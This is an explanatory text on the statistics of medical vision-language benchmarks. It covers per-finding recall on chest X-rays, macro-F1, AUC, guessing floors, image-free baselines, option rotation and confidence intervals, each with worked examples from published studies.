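ChestX-ray14 holds 112,120 frontal chest X-rays. Kale and Bajwa drew 72 images for each of the 84 combinations of sex (two), age band (three), finding (seven) and label (present or absent), for a total of 6,048 items from 4,054 patients. For each item, the model has to judge whether the X-ray shows evidence of one finding, answer yes or no, and then explain briefly.

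The tests covered five models with downloadable weights. Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B are medical versions of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so differences among these three reflect the further training. The last column of the table measures how much a model's answers depend on the image. It is the rate at which answers change when another patient's X-ray with the opposite label replaces the original, minus the rate at which they change after a slight rotation and change of brightness of the original.

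| Model | "Yes" answers | Accuracy | Dependence on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 42.3% | 69.8% | 0.418 |
| Lingshu-7B | 48.8% | 62.0% | 0.457 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 14.7% | 53.4% | 0.091 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.9% | 51.8% | 0.075 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 1.4% | 50.2% | undefined |

MedVLM-R1 answered "no" to nearly everything, and Kale and Bajwa left it out of the breakdown by finding. The table below gives the other four models' recall on the 432 positive images for each finding.

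| Finding | MedGemma-4B | Lingshu-7B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 94.7% | 63.2% | 48.4% | 1.9% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 73.8% | 51.2% | 12.3% | 29.2% |
| Effusion (fluid around the lung) | 78.7% | 70.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Infiltration (hazy patches in the lung) | 60.4% | 58.6% | 64.1% | 40.0% |
| Mass | 46.1% | 61.6% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Nodule | 43.3% | 53.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
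| Pneumothorax | 37.7% | 67.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B detected none of the 432 pneumothoraces. They still generated fluent explanations, which described what a collapsed lung would look like and then stated that the image did not show one.

Recall alone would make HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B look better at detecting atelectasis than it is. Its recall is 48.4%, but its balanced accuracy is about 50%, so it answers "yes" to about half of the images whether or not the finding is present. Both weak models have a balanced accuracy of 50% on five of the seven findings. Because every finding has the same number of items, overall accuracy in this audit is the mean of the seven balanced accuracies. The two models' small margin over chance must therefore come entirely from cardiomegaly and infiltration, where they average about 62% and 56%.

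The paper's title claims that aggregate accuracy hides such failures. This is somewhat overstated for the two worst models, since an accuracy of 52% or 53% is already a warning on a test where guessing scores 50%. Aggregate accuracy hides more about MedGemma-4B, which has the highest overall accuracy but is less accurate than Lingshu-7B on pneumothorax (66.3% against 76.7%) and flags atelectasis in most healthy lungs. Lingshu-7B is the only model with a balanced accuracy above 59% on every finding.

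Subtask failures are even harder to spot in other benchmarks' scores. On MedRCube's multiple-choice chest items, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Lingshu-7B score 54.9%, 56.9% and 62.3%. You can't tell from these scores that two of the three models never report a pneumothorax when asked directly.

### Could something else explain the zeros?

Kale and Bajwa checked the most likely alternative explanations. They tried four prompts: the original, a bare question, a demand for a one-word answer, and an instruction to act as a clinician. Qwen2.5-VL-7B never answered "yes" to a pneumothorax under any of them, for a total of 1,728 misses. The one-word prompt raised HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B's recall to 79.2% on nodules and 69.4% on effusions, but false alarms rose by about as much. Its recall on pneumothorax reached only 6.2%.

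Image size made no difference, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed the same 100 cases at 512 pixels and at the original 1,024. Overlapping diseases did not explain the failure either. On 210 images whose only label was pneumothorax, both weak models found no cases, while MedGemma-4B found 35.2% and Lingshu-7B 60.0%. The models could answer "yes" to other questions about the same X-rays, such as whether the image showed a human ribcage.

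MedGemma's recall rose from 37.7% in its 4B version to 56.5% in its 27B version. Greater size hardly helped Qwen2.5-VL, whose 72B version, ten times the size of the smaller one, found 19 of the 432 cases (4.4%).

Software extracted ChestX-ray14's labels from radiology reports, and many of its pneumothorax images include a drain. For the most important check, Kale and Bajwa therefore repeated the test on SIIM-ACR, a dataset in which radiologists outlined each pneumothorax by hand. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and MedVLM-R1 again found none of 432 pneumothoraces, not even the 144 largest. Lingshu-7B found 86.1%, with false alarms on 25.0% of negative images, and MedGemma-4B found 47.0%, with false alarms on 4.9%.

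These checks make the pneumothorax result convincing. The results for the other six findings are less secure because their labels come from reports alone. The main comparison also covers only yes/no questions and small models with downloadable weights (2 to 7 billion parameters). A current commercial model could behave quite differently.

### Macro-F1

Many questions have more than two possible answers, so recall and specificity for a single finding are not enough. F1 can be calculated separately for each possible answer. It is twice the number of times the model gave that answer correctly, divided by the sum of the number of times the model gave it and the number of times it was the correct answer. Macro-F1 is the unweighted mean of these scores.

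In the atelectasis example, "yes" has an F1 of 2 × 409 ÷ (704 + 432) = 0.720, and "no" has 2 × 137 ÷ (160 + 432) = 0.463, so macro-F1 is 0.591. With ten times as many negative images and the same recall and specificity, macro-F1 would fall to 0.348, while balanced accuracy would stay at 0.632. Macro-F1 scores are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same mix of answers.

Accuracy gives more weight to common answers, while macro-F1 weights all answers equally, so the two often rank models differently. In Fu and colleagues' breast-imaging benchmark, accuracy and macro-F1 put 15 of the 66 pairs of models in opposite orders on diagnosis and 15 on the standard assessment category. There were fewest reversals, four, on classifying lesions as benign or malignant, a subtask with few possible answers.

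Some of the reversals are large. In classifying the type of finding in a mammogram, Qwen3-VL-32B has the best accuracy, 54.65%, but a macro-F1 of 13.25%. BreastGPT-8B, a specialised breast-imaging model, has the best macro-F1, 16.96%, with an accuracy of 35.73%. To score this way, Qwen3-VL-32B must be getting most of its correct answers from one or two common findings.

Across all the tasks, QoQ-Med-7B is 12.6 points more accurate than MedGemma-4B (45.42% against 32.84%) but scores slightly lower on macro-F1 (22.89% against 23.99%). The accuracy lead is a poor guide for someone who needs a model to recognise uncommon lesions.

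Macro-F1 can also rank a useless model first. One task in Fu and colleagues' second benchmark, which uses skin images, is to decide whether a lesion has a "negative network", a pattern of pale lines. Hulu-Med-7B had the highest accuracy (95.2%) and macro-F1 (48.8%) of 11 models. A model that answered "no" to all 333 images would get the same scores if 16 of them had the pattern. Its F1 would be 2 × 317 ÷ (333 + 317) = 0.975 for "no" and 0 for "yes", which average to 0.488. If that is what happened, the top-ranked model never found the pattern. Recall for each answer would show this, so it belongs next to macro-F1 for rare findings.

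### AUC

Some benchmarks collect a confidence score from the model for each image and rank the images by score. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores rank images no better than chance, and 1 means they separate positive and negative images perfectly.

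Suppose a model gives three images with a disease probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, and three images without it 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05. The positive image has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs of one positive and one negative image, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. But if the model answers "yes" only above 0.5, it answers "no" to all six images, and its recall is zero.

In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) found nearly this pattern in a commercial model. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford, with 750 positive and 750 negative images for each of three findings. Each model had to answer "present" or "absent" and give its confidence from 0 to 100. Haupt and colleagues converted the answer and confidence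 into a probability that the finding was present, so "absent" with a confidence of 80 became 0.20. The table adds balanced accuracy, computed from their figures.

| Finding | Model | AUC | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | GPT-5.4 | 0.859 | 29.3% | 97.7% | 63.5% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.742 | 64.8% | 73.1% | 68.9% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.760 | 91.6% | 44.9% | 68.3% |
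| Pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) | GPT-5.4 | 0.836 | 4.3% | 99.7% | 52.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.761 | 87.6% | 46.1% | 66.9% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.745 | 97.3% | 24.1% | 60.7% |
| Pleural effusion | GPT-5.4 | 0.883 | 42.4% | 97.9% | 70.1% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.698 | 39.6% | 86.3% | 62.9% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.770 | 67.3% | 80.4% | 73.9% |

GPT-5.4 has the best AUC on all three findings but the worst balanced accuracy on two of them. It found 32 of the 750 cases of pulmonary oedema. Its confidence scores still separated patients with oedema from those without better than the other two models' scores did, but its threshold for answering "present" was far too high.

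The right ranking depends on who uses the model. A hospital with its own labelled images could collect the confidence scores and choose a lower cut-off, and GPT-5.4 would then be the best starting point of the three. A doctor who types a question and reads the answer cannot change the cut-off and would miss 96% of the oedemas. A benchmark for that doctor has to report recall and specificity at the model's own cut-off, with AUC as an addition.

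The study has limits that affect the size of its scores. Its labels come from radiology reports, and it used one prompt. It excluded images that showed more than one of the three findings, which makes the test easier than clinical work. The models returned only a few distinct confidence levels, so the AUC values are fairly coarse.

The same split is less pronounced in Kale and Bajwa's weak models. Ranking the 864 pneumothorax items by how strongly each model leaned towards "yes" gives an AUC of 0.586 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.641 for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, against 0.841 for Lingshu-7B. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect pneumothorax from the models' internal activations. On the SIIM-ACR images it reached an AUC of 0.716 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.746 for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, so both models contain some information about pneumothorax that their answers don't reflect.

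Better prompts or further training might draw out this information, but the probe does not prove that the models use it. On ChestX-ray14 the probe relied partly on chest drains, which is an example of hidden stratification within the audit itself. Excluding the images that showed a drain lowered the probe's AUC for Lingshu-7B from 0.786 to 0.598, although only 92 positive images remained.

### Patient subgroups

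Results can also be broken down by age, sex and ethnicity, since a model can do worse for one group of patients without this showing in its overall score. Haupt and colleagues balanced their images by sex and found mostly small differences. The clearest difference was in false alarms. On cardiomegaly, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a specificity of 49.3% for men and 40.5% for women, and Claude Opus 4.5 showed a similar gap on oedema (49.9% against 42.4%). However, they made 27 comparisons between the sexes, so one or two such gaps would be expected by chance. Kale and Bajwa found no difference by sex or age after correcting for the number of comparisons.

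Yang and colleagues found much larger gaps in earlier image classifiers trained for a single task. The rate of missed disease differed between age groups by as much as 30 percentage points. Training methods meant to close these gaps worked on images from the same source, but not reliably on images from other hospitals. In five of 16 combinations of finding and patient attribute, the models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair elsewhere. Subgroup results from one hospital are therefore a weak guide to results at another, and many benchmarks lack the patient information needed to calculate them. Only two of the six chest X-ray collections in that study list patients' race.

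## Setting a floor for each subtask: guessing, answer options and missing images

In MedRCube, GPT-5.1 scored 52.84% on disease diagnosis, 37.50% on severity grading and 21.79% on abnormality diagnosis. Random guessing scored 28.63%, 28.52% and 21.40% on the same items. GPT-5.1 was therefore much better than guessing at disease diagnosis, slightly better at severity grading and about the same at abnormality diagnosis.

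Each subtask needs its own floor, the score a model can reach without the ability the subtask is meant to test. Random guessing gives the lowest reasonable floor, but the real floor is often higher because the wording of a question or its options can give away part of the answer.

### Chance levels

Someone guessing at random gets an item with k options right 1/k of the time, so a subtask's chance level is the average of 1/k over its items. If 60 items have four options and 40 are yes/no questions, the chance level is (60 × 25% + 40 × 50%) ÷ 100 = 35%.

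Bao and colleagues list a random-guessing score for each subtask in MedRCube, from 21.40% for abnormality diagnosis to 29.13% for breast images. These scores match whole numbers of correct answers, such as 71 of 300 for view recognition and 110 of 514 for abnormality diagnosis, so they probably come from one simulated run of guesses. If so, the low abnormality score could be bad luck, with a true chance level of 25%. The 28.63% on disease diagnosis is too far above 25% to be luck on 2,445 items, so some items probably have fewer than four options. Calculating the chance level from the number of options avoids this random variation.

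Some strategies that ignore the image beat random guessing. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), answering "no" to all 2,548 yes/no questions scores 52.0%, and a text-only language model scores 55.3%. If 80% of the correct answers in a subtask were "no", always answering "no" would raise the floor to 80% for accuracy, but the floor for balanced accuracy would stay at 50%.

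### Rescaling a score

Rescaling places a score between its floor and 100%:

rescaled score = (score − floor) ÷ (100 − floor) × 100%

For GPT-5.1 on disease diagnosis, the rescaled score is (52.84 − 28.63) ÷ (100 − 28.63) = 33.9%. The same calculation gives 12.6% for severity grading and 0.5% for abnormality diagnosis. If a model guessed at random on every item it couldn't solve, the rescaled score would be the share of items it could solve. Models can also rule out one or two options and guess among the rest, so the score is only a rough measure of that share.

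Rescaling is most useful for comparing subtasks with different chance levels. In Kale and Bajwa's audit, MedGemma-4B's balanced accuracy of 63.2% on atelectasis rescales to only 26.4%, because the test consists of yes/no questions with a floor of 50%. Without rescaling, that result looks better than GPT-5.1's 52.84% on disease diagnosis. Models tested on the same subtask share a floor, so rescaling doesn't change their order.

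A raw score below the floor becomes negative when rescaled. Claude Opus 4.5 has a rescaled score of −1.5% on abnormality diagnosis, which is best read as zero. Rescaling also magnifies sampling noise, doubling it on yes/no questions, so the raw score and the floor should appear next to the rescaled score.

### MedRCube without the images

An image-free baseline is a model's score when it gets the question and answer options but no image. Bao and colleagues ran this test on six of their 33 models. Overall accuracy fell to between 27.28% and 34.15%, compared with 25.64% for random guessing. They concluded that most models drop to nearly the level of guessing, but the scores on individual tasks are less reassuring.

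| Task | Random guessing | GPT-5.1, no image | GPT-5.1, with image | Gemini-3-Pro, no image | Gemini-3-Pro, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modality recognition | 24.22% | 37.98% | 85.66% | 17.76% | 83.53% |
| View recognition | 23.67% | 17.33% | 61.00% | 19.00% | 71.33% |
| Protocol recognition | 24.57% | 14.00% | 33.71% | 19.14% | 37.86% |
| Organ recognition | 24.37% | 47.20% | 74.70% | 39.63% | 84.25% |
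| Locating a lesion | 23.00% | 40.10% | 35.20% | 60.00% | 45.30% |
| Abnormality diagnosis | 21.40% | 18.12% | 21.79% | 17.63% | 42.02% |
| Disease diagnosis | 28.63% | 31.34% | 52.84% | 25.71% | 57.91% |
| Severity grading | 28.52% | 25.43% | 37.50% | 30.13% | 35.39% |

Gemini-3-Pro located 60.00% of 1,000 lesions without the images and 45.30% with them. None of the 33 models reached 60% with the images. The best, InternVL3.5-38B, scored 55.90% with them and 51.40% without.

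Gemini-3-Pro scores 30.36% overall without images, which does not look alarming because lesion location makes up only 13% of the items. On the other 6,626 items, it scores 25.9% without images, compared with 26.0% for random guessing. Only the subtask breakdown shows that almost all of its advantage over guessing comes from lesion location.

All six models beat random guessing on lesion location without the images, five of them by 10 points or more, so the cue probably lies in the items and not in a quirk of Gemini-3-Pro. There are several possible causes:

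- **The options.** If the wrong locations were shifted copies of the correct one, the correct box would tend to overlap most with the others. Bao and colleagues describe how they built options for diseases, abnormalities and fixed lists of answers, but give no separate method for locations.
- **The distribution of answers.** If most lesions lie in the same part of the image, a model can do well by always choosing that part.
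- **Medical knowledge.** Some diseases favour certain places, so a question that names the disease can narrow down the location.

None of these causes explains why the image made the answers worse. The model may have relied on a good textual cue when it had no image, and on its own poor reading of the image when it had one. The text of the items is public, so a reader could check the first two causes by comparing the boxes within each item and counting the correct answers by position.

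The quality review was unlikely to catch this because it checked whether the wording of each question called for visual information, and a question about the position of a lesion clearly does. GPT-5.1, which applied that rubric, could answer 40% of these questions without seeing an image.

Claude Opus 4.5's 19-point lead over GPT-5.1 on lesion location may therefore reflect better use of textual cues rather than better image interpretation. The image-free test did not include Claude, so the published results don't show which explanation is correct. The disease diagnosis comparison is more reliable because the six models tested without images scored between 25.71% and 35.39% on that task, close to the 28.63% expected from guessing.

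### Where the textual cues come from

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from two sets of multiple-choice questions, labelled NEJM and JAMA after the medical journals. Without the images, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 80.89% to 67.56% on the NEJM questions and from 86.59% to 82.91% on the JAMA questions. Each question includes a short description of the patient, which can be enough for a diagnosis, so a high score without images is not necessarily a flaw.

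A stricter test used 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Each question had five options, so chance accuracy was 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them.

Gu and colleagues next replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions, one at a time. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell steadily, reaching 20.0% when all four had been replaced. With the image, it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, because a model that can see the image can easily rule out unrelated options. The original wrong options had evidently helped the model find the right one without the image, perhaps because certain sets of diagnoses often appear with the same answer.

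Shuffling the answer options gave weaker evidence. GPT-5's score without images fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, a difference of only 10 questions, and the score of OpenAI's o4-mini did not change.

They also replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. A model that ignored the images would have done much worse, so GPT-5 was using them at least some of the time. The new images may also have been harder to read, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge.

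### Follow-up studies in 2026

In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy on average, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end of that range. The models often described the missing image in detail, as if they had seen it.

The mirage score, the ratio of image-free to normal accuracy, counts random guessing as evidence of a problem. Gemini-3-Pro's mirage score on MedRCube would be 30.36 ÷ 59.35 = 51%, but random guessing alone would give 25.64 ÷ 59.35 = 43%. Image-free accuracy minus the chance level is easier to interpret. *NeuroQA* (2026), a benchmark of brain MRI scans, reports this margin for several public benchmarks, including 24.2 points for MedBookVQA, which draws on medical textbooks.

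On NeuroQA, the chance level is 39.5% and the image-free floor is 49.4%. This gap of about 10 points is the smallest among the benchmarks compared. Clinicians averaged 48.9% on a subset of 100 items, no better than the image-free floor, so a model that matches them may not be using the scans.

Textual cues can help a model much more on some tasks than on others within one benchmark. *SurgCheck* (2026) tested a model trained on questions about surgical images. Without the images, its score fell only from 79.4 to 72.6 on naming the surgical action and from 52.6 to 47.8 on naming the target. The anatomy and "triplet" tasks did depend on the image when the questions had fewer textual cues. The model scored 20.3 and 16.5 on these versions with the image, against 11.1 and 6.4 on the original questions without it.

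### How to measure an image-free baseline

The no-image baseline depends on the prompt. Asadi and colleagues found that accuracy was markedly lower when they told a model that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they asked the usual question and left the image out. A benchmark builder who uses the guessing prompt to find and remove questions that can be answered without the image will therefore miss some of them. It is safer to keep the normal prompt and remove only the image.

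Some models score below chance without images. GPT-4o scored 3.4% on Gu and colleagues' 175 questions because it often refused to answer. Refusing is sensible, but it makes the score useless as a floor. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), two small models fell to 21.9% on four-option questions, which the paper attributes to the models defaulting to the same answer position. Refusals or unreadable answers might also explain why HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B scored 4.83% on MedRCube's abnormality diagnosis without images. A report should count refusals separately and use the chance level as the floor whenever it is higher than the image-free score.

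A weak model can also make a benchmark seem to require images when it doesn't. In *Medical-Checklist*, Limanond, Suganuma and Okatani (2026) asked models to choose between a correct caption and one with a medical term swapped at random. They argue that models cannot solve the test from text alone, partly because LLaVA-Med, an early medical model, scored only 54.25%. But LLaVA-Med gave a usable answer to just 48.4% of the questions, and the score covers only those. A stronger language model might well spot the nonsensical captions without an image.

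Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, to exploit the cues. They trained it on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On the held-out test questions, it beat all the leading commercial models they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This floor is demanding, since most models have not had such training, but it is the right one for judging a model trained on the same benchmark's public questions.

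Models should be compared against the same floor, and a reasonable choice is the highest score that any strong model reaches without the image. On MedRCube's lesion location subtask, that floor is 60.0%, and every model scores at or below it. The subtask therefore can't reliably show which models can find lesions, and its items need to be fixed before anyone uses the score.

Comparing a model's answers with and without the image, question by question, shows what the image contributes. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese licensing exam questions, does this for 2,579 questions with images. It counts the questions a model answers correctly both times, only with the image, only without it, and neither time. The net effect of the image is the number answered correctly only with it minus the number answered correctly only without it. For Gemini-3-Pro on lesion location, the net effect is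 −147, so the model answered at least 147 of these questions correctly only without the image.

*MedQA-MM* (2026) recommends that benchmark releases report results under four conditions: the full item, the options alone, the question and options without the image, and the image and options without the question. The options-only condition is worth including because Pokrywka, Grzybowski and Lasik (2026), in *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, found that models beat chance on specialist exam questions when shown only the answer choices.

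### Closed and open questions

Open questions, such as those in MMBU, avoid cues in the answer options by leaving the options out. The table gives the average scores of the 21 models that D'Cunha and colleagues compared on both open and closed questions. The last column rescales the closed scores by the chance level.

| Task | Random choice | Closed | Open | Gap | Closed, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
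| Classification of the whole image | 0.199 | 0.308 | 0.067 | 0.241 | 0.136 |
| Classification of a region in a box | 0.162 | 0.215 | 0.138 | 0.077 | 0.063 |
| Classification of an outlined region | 0.183 | 0.300 | 0.055 | 0.245 | 0.143 |
| Object detection | 0.172 | 0.066 | 0.025 | 0.040 | −0.128 |

On every task except classifying a region in a box, models lose most of their score when they must produce the answer instead of choosing from options. Guessing accounts for part of each gap. On whole images, correcting for guessing lowers the closed score from 0.308 to 0.136, which is still twice the open score. For regions in a box, the corrected closed score is lower than the open score, so the options seem to help with little besides guessing. D'Cunha and colleagues caution that the gaps also reflect differences in scoring and in the form of the answer.

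On closed object detection, every model except Claude Opus 5 scored below random choice, which is about 0.172. Scores far below chance are a sign of a problem with the test or the answer format, because a model that knew nothing could reach chance by guessing. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.006. The scoring program counts any answer it cannot match to an option as wrong, so this model may have been writing out coordinates instead of choosing a box. The prompt also seems to matter, since Opus 5 did much better in the separate evaluation with longer prompts. When a score falls below the floor, someone should read the raw answers before concluding that the model cannot detect objects.

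The text of MMBU's closed questions reveals little about the answers. Without images, five models with downloadable weights averaged 0.182, against 0.180 for random choice, and the best scored 0.226. However, these figures are averages over tasks, so they could hide a leak in one task, as MedRCube's total did for lesion location.

### Rotating the options

Open questions are hard to score, so many benchmarks keep the answer options and test whether the answer depends on their order. *CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue under a microscope. Each of its 436 teaching cases has several images of one lesion and ten possible diagnoses. Every model answers each question ten times, with the options rotated differently each time, and a question counts as correct only if all ten answers are right.

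Random guessing scores 10% on a single pass and almost zero under this rotation rule. The best of 28 models with downloadable weights fell from 50.6% to 17.9%, and the best of four commercial models from 78.3% to 61.7%. The rule can also reverse a ranking. Lingshu-7B beats Qwen3-VL-8B on a single pass, 33.6% to 30.2%, but scores lower under rotation, 5.7% to 10.6%.

A model could score 50% in a single pass by always getting the same half of the cases right, or by having a 50% chance on every case. If a case counts only when the model answers it correctly in all ten rotations, the first model would still score 50%, but the second would drop to about 0.1%. Even a model with a 95% chance of answering a given case correctly in each rotation would pass all ten only 60% of the time. Reporting both scores shows how much of the accuracy is stable.

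Rotating the answer options removes the benefit of always choosing the same letter, but other simple strategies can still work. In one CaseScope task, a model has to say which of a case's images shows a given finding. The options rotate, but the images stay in the same order. Guessing independently on each rotation would pass all rotations on 8.5% of the items, while always naming the same image is right on 31.5%. All four commercial models were clearly above the 31.5% floor, but only six of the 28 others were.

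### Luck rate and shortcut probability

A model can also reach the right diagnosis without understanding the image it is looking at. To look for this, Bao and colleagues chose 300 images from MedRCube and paired questions about each one. The first is a prerequisite question, such as which organ the image shows, and the second asks for a diagnosis or a similar judgement. Each pair has four possible outcomes: both answers right (A), only the prerequisite right (B), both wrong (C), or only the diagnosis right (D). They define two measures from the counts:

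luck rate = D ÷ (A + D)

shortcut probability = D ÷ (C + D)

The luck rate is the share of correct diagnoses for which the model got the prerequisite wrong. The shortcut probability is the chance that a model gets the diagnosis right after failing the prerequisite. These invented results for two models on 300 pairs show how they behave:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| A: both right | 60 | 170 |
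| B: only the prerequisite right | 60 | 80 |
| C: both wrong | 130 | 25 |
| D: only the diagnosis right | 50 | 25 |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 110 ÷ 300 = 36.7% | 195 ÷ 300 = 65.0% |
| Luck rate | 50 ÷ 110 = 45.5% | 25 ÷ 195 = 12.8% |
| Shortcut probability | 50 ÷ 180 = 27.8% | 25 ÷ 50 = 50.0% |

In the real results, the luck rate was below 10% for leading models such as Lingshu and GPT-5.1, and above 60% for LLaVA-Med and MedDr-40B, whose overall accuracy is close to what guessing would give. Across models, shortcut probability correlated with diagnostic accuracy at 0.693. Bao and colleagues conclude that stronger models are also becoming "better gamblers" that take shortcuts more successfully.

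The correlation is weak evidence for this, because shortcut probability is part of diagnostic accuracy. A model's diagnostic accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracy after passing the prerequisite and its accuracy after failing it (the shortcut probability). If the prerequisite and diagnostic answers were unrelated, shortcut probability would equal diagnostic accuracy for every model, and the correlation would be 1 whether or not any model took shortcuts.

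Bao and colleagues argue that if models improved by understanding images better, D would not grow, so shortcut probability would not rise with accuracy. The invented example is a counterexample, because the stronger model has half as many unsupported diagnoses as the weaker one but almost twice the shortcut probability. This happens because C fell even faster than D. Luck rate is lower for the stronger model, which fits the ordinary view that it is more reliable.

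A model that fails a prerequisite, for example by misnaming a structure in the image, may still recognise the disease from other features, which is not necessarily a shortcut. The prerequisites can also include questions about a lesion's location, and MedRCube's location questions partly measure something other than vision. A model that guessed would get roughly a quarter of the diagnoses right after failing any prerequisite, so shortcut probability needs a floor too.

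A better test would take the diagnostic questions where a model failed the prerequisite and compare its accuracy on them with and without the images. If the two accuracies were similar, the model would be guessing or using cues in the text. If accuracy were much higher with the images, the model would be using something in them, either real signs of the disease or a giveaway such as the chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Someone would have to look at the images to tell which.

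## Telling real differences from sampling noise

On MedRCube's 420 heart items, GPT-5.1 got 224 right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 248. This 5.7-point gap may be luck, since the two models could score the same on another 420 heart items of the same kind. Luck can't explain the 19-point gap between the same models on locating lesions. Bao and colleagues print both results in one table without any measure of uncertainty, so readers have to work out which gaps are real.

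### An interval for one score

A score on a limited number of items is an estimate of the model's true score, meaning the accuracy it would reach on an unlimited supply of similar items. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, built by a method that captures the true score in 95% of repeated tests. For an accuracy p on n items, the simplest method, the Wald interval, is

interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

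For GPT-5.1 on heart items, p is 0.533 and n is 420. The square root comes to 0.0243, so the half-width is 4.8 points.

| MedRCube items | Number | GPT-5.1's score | Half-width | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,626 | 53.36% | 1.1 points | 52.2% to 54.5% |
| Disease diagnosis | 2,445 | 52.84% | 2.0 points | 50.9% to 54.8% |
| Locating a lesion | 1,000 | 35.20% | 3.0 points | 32.2% to 38.2% |
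| Heart | 420 | 53.33% | 4.8 points | 48.6% to 58.1% |
| View recognition | 300 | 61.00% | 5.5 points | 55.5% to 66.5% |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many items. On a subtask with 22 items, the 95% interval around a score of 50% runs from about 29% to 71%.

The Wald interval breaks down in small groups and near 0% or 100%. For a model that answers all 21 items in a group correctly, it runs from 100% to 100%, as if the model could never make a mistake. The Wilson interval avoids this:

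interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p × (1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

It gives 84.5% to 100% for the same 21 items. On the 420 heart items, the two methods agree to within 0.1 percentage points.

In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) used 24 medical imaging tasks to measure how often different kinds of confidence interval capture the true score. A reliable interval requires from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the metric and the type of task. Averages that weight all classes equally, such as macro-F1, need more cases than pooled scores, probably because rare classes may have only a few images.

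These intervals account only for random variation in which items were included in the test. Wrong labels, cues in the answer options and differences between hospitals add further uncertainty.

### The gap between two models

If two models had answered separate sets of items, the standard error of the gap between them (its typical sampling error) would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. On heart items, the standard errors are 2.43 points for GPT-5.1 and 2.40 for Claude Opus 4.5, which combine to 3.42. The gap is then 5.7 ± 6.7 points, a 95% interval that runs from 1.0 in GPT-5.1's favour to 12.4 in Claude's. On the roughly 1,000 lesion items, the same calculation gives an interval of 14.8 to 23.4 points, well above zero.

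But the two models answered the same items, so comparing their answers item by item is usually more precise. Items that both models get right or both get wrong don't show which is better, so McNemar's test uses only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

*MedJev* (2026) provides the counts for a worked example. MedJev-4B is a medical model, derived from Qwen3.5-4B, that scores the answer options directly instead of writing out an answer. On 720 clinical cases with five possible diagnoses each, MedJev-4B got 374 right and Qwen3.5-4B got 262.

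| | Qwen3.5-4B right | Qwen3.5-4B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedJev-4B right | 153 | 221 |
| MedJev-4B wrong | 109 | 237 |

The models disagree on 221 + 109 = 330 cases. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin flip, and MedJev-4B would win about 165, with a standard deviation of √330 ÷ 2 = 9.1. Its 221 wins are 6.2 standard deviations above that. The p-value, the chance of a split at least this uneven between equally good models, is less than one in a million. The 15.6-point gap has a 95% interval of 10.7 to 20.4 points.

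On 624 chest X-rays of children, MedJev-4B led Qwen3.5-4B by nine images, or 1.44 percentage points, with an interval from −0.80 to 3.69, so the lead could be noise. A small p-value also doesn't explain why a model is ahead. MedJev-4B had been trained on the training questions of all four benchmarks in the comparison, while Qwen3.5-4B was used as released.

Applied to MedRCube, the paired test makes the heart result less settled than the first calculation suggests. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 24 more of the 420 heart items correctly than the other model. McNemar's test gives that lead a p-value below 0.05 if exactly one of the two models was right on fewer than about 140 items. If their answers were unrelated, this would happen on about 207 items, but models tend to find the same items hard, so the true number is probably lower. MedJev-4B and Qwen3.5-4B disagreed on 46% of the clinical cases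 but on only 29% of 33,430 questions about figures from medical papers. A 29% rate on the heart items would mean 121 disagreements, which would make the lead significant, while a 46% rate would not. The published totals don't show how often the two models disagreed, so settling the heart comparison would take the item-level answers.

The lead on lesion location is very unlikely to be sampling noise, however much the two models' correct answers overlap. Even if they had never located the same lesion, they would have disagreed on 895 items, and a lead of 191 would still be 6.4 standard deviations from an even split.

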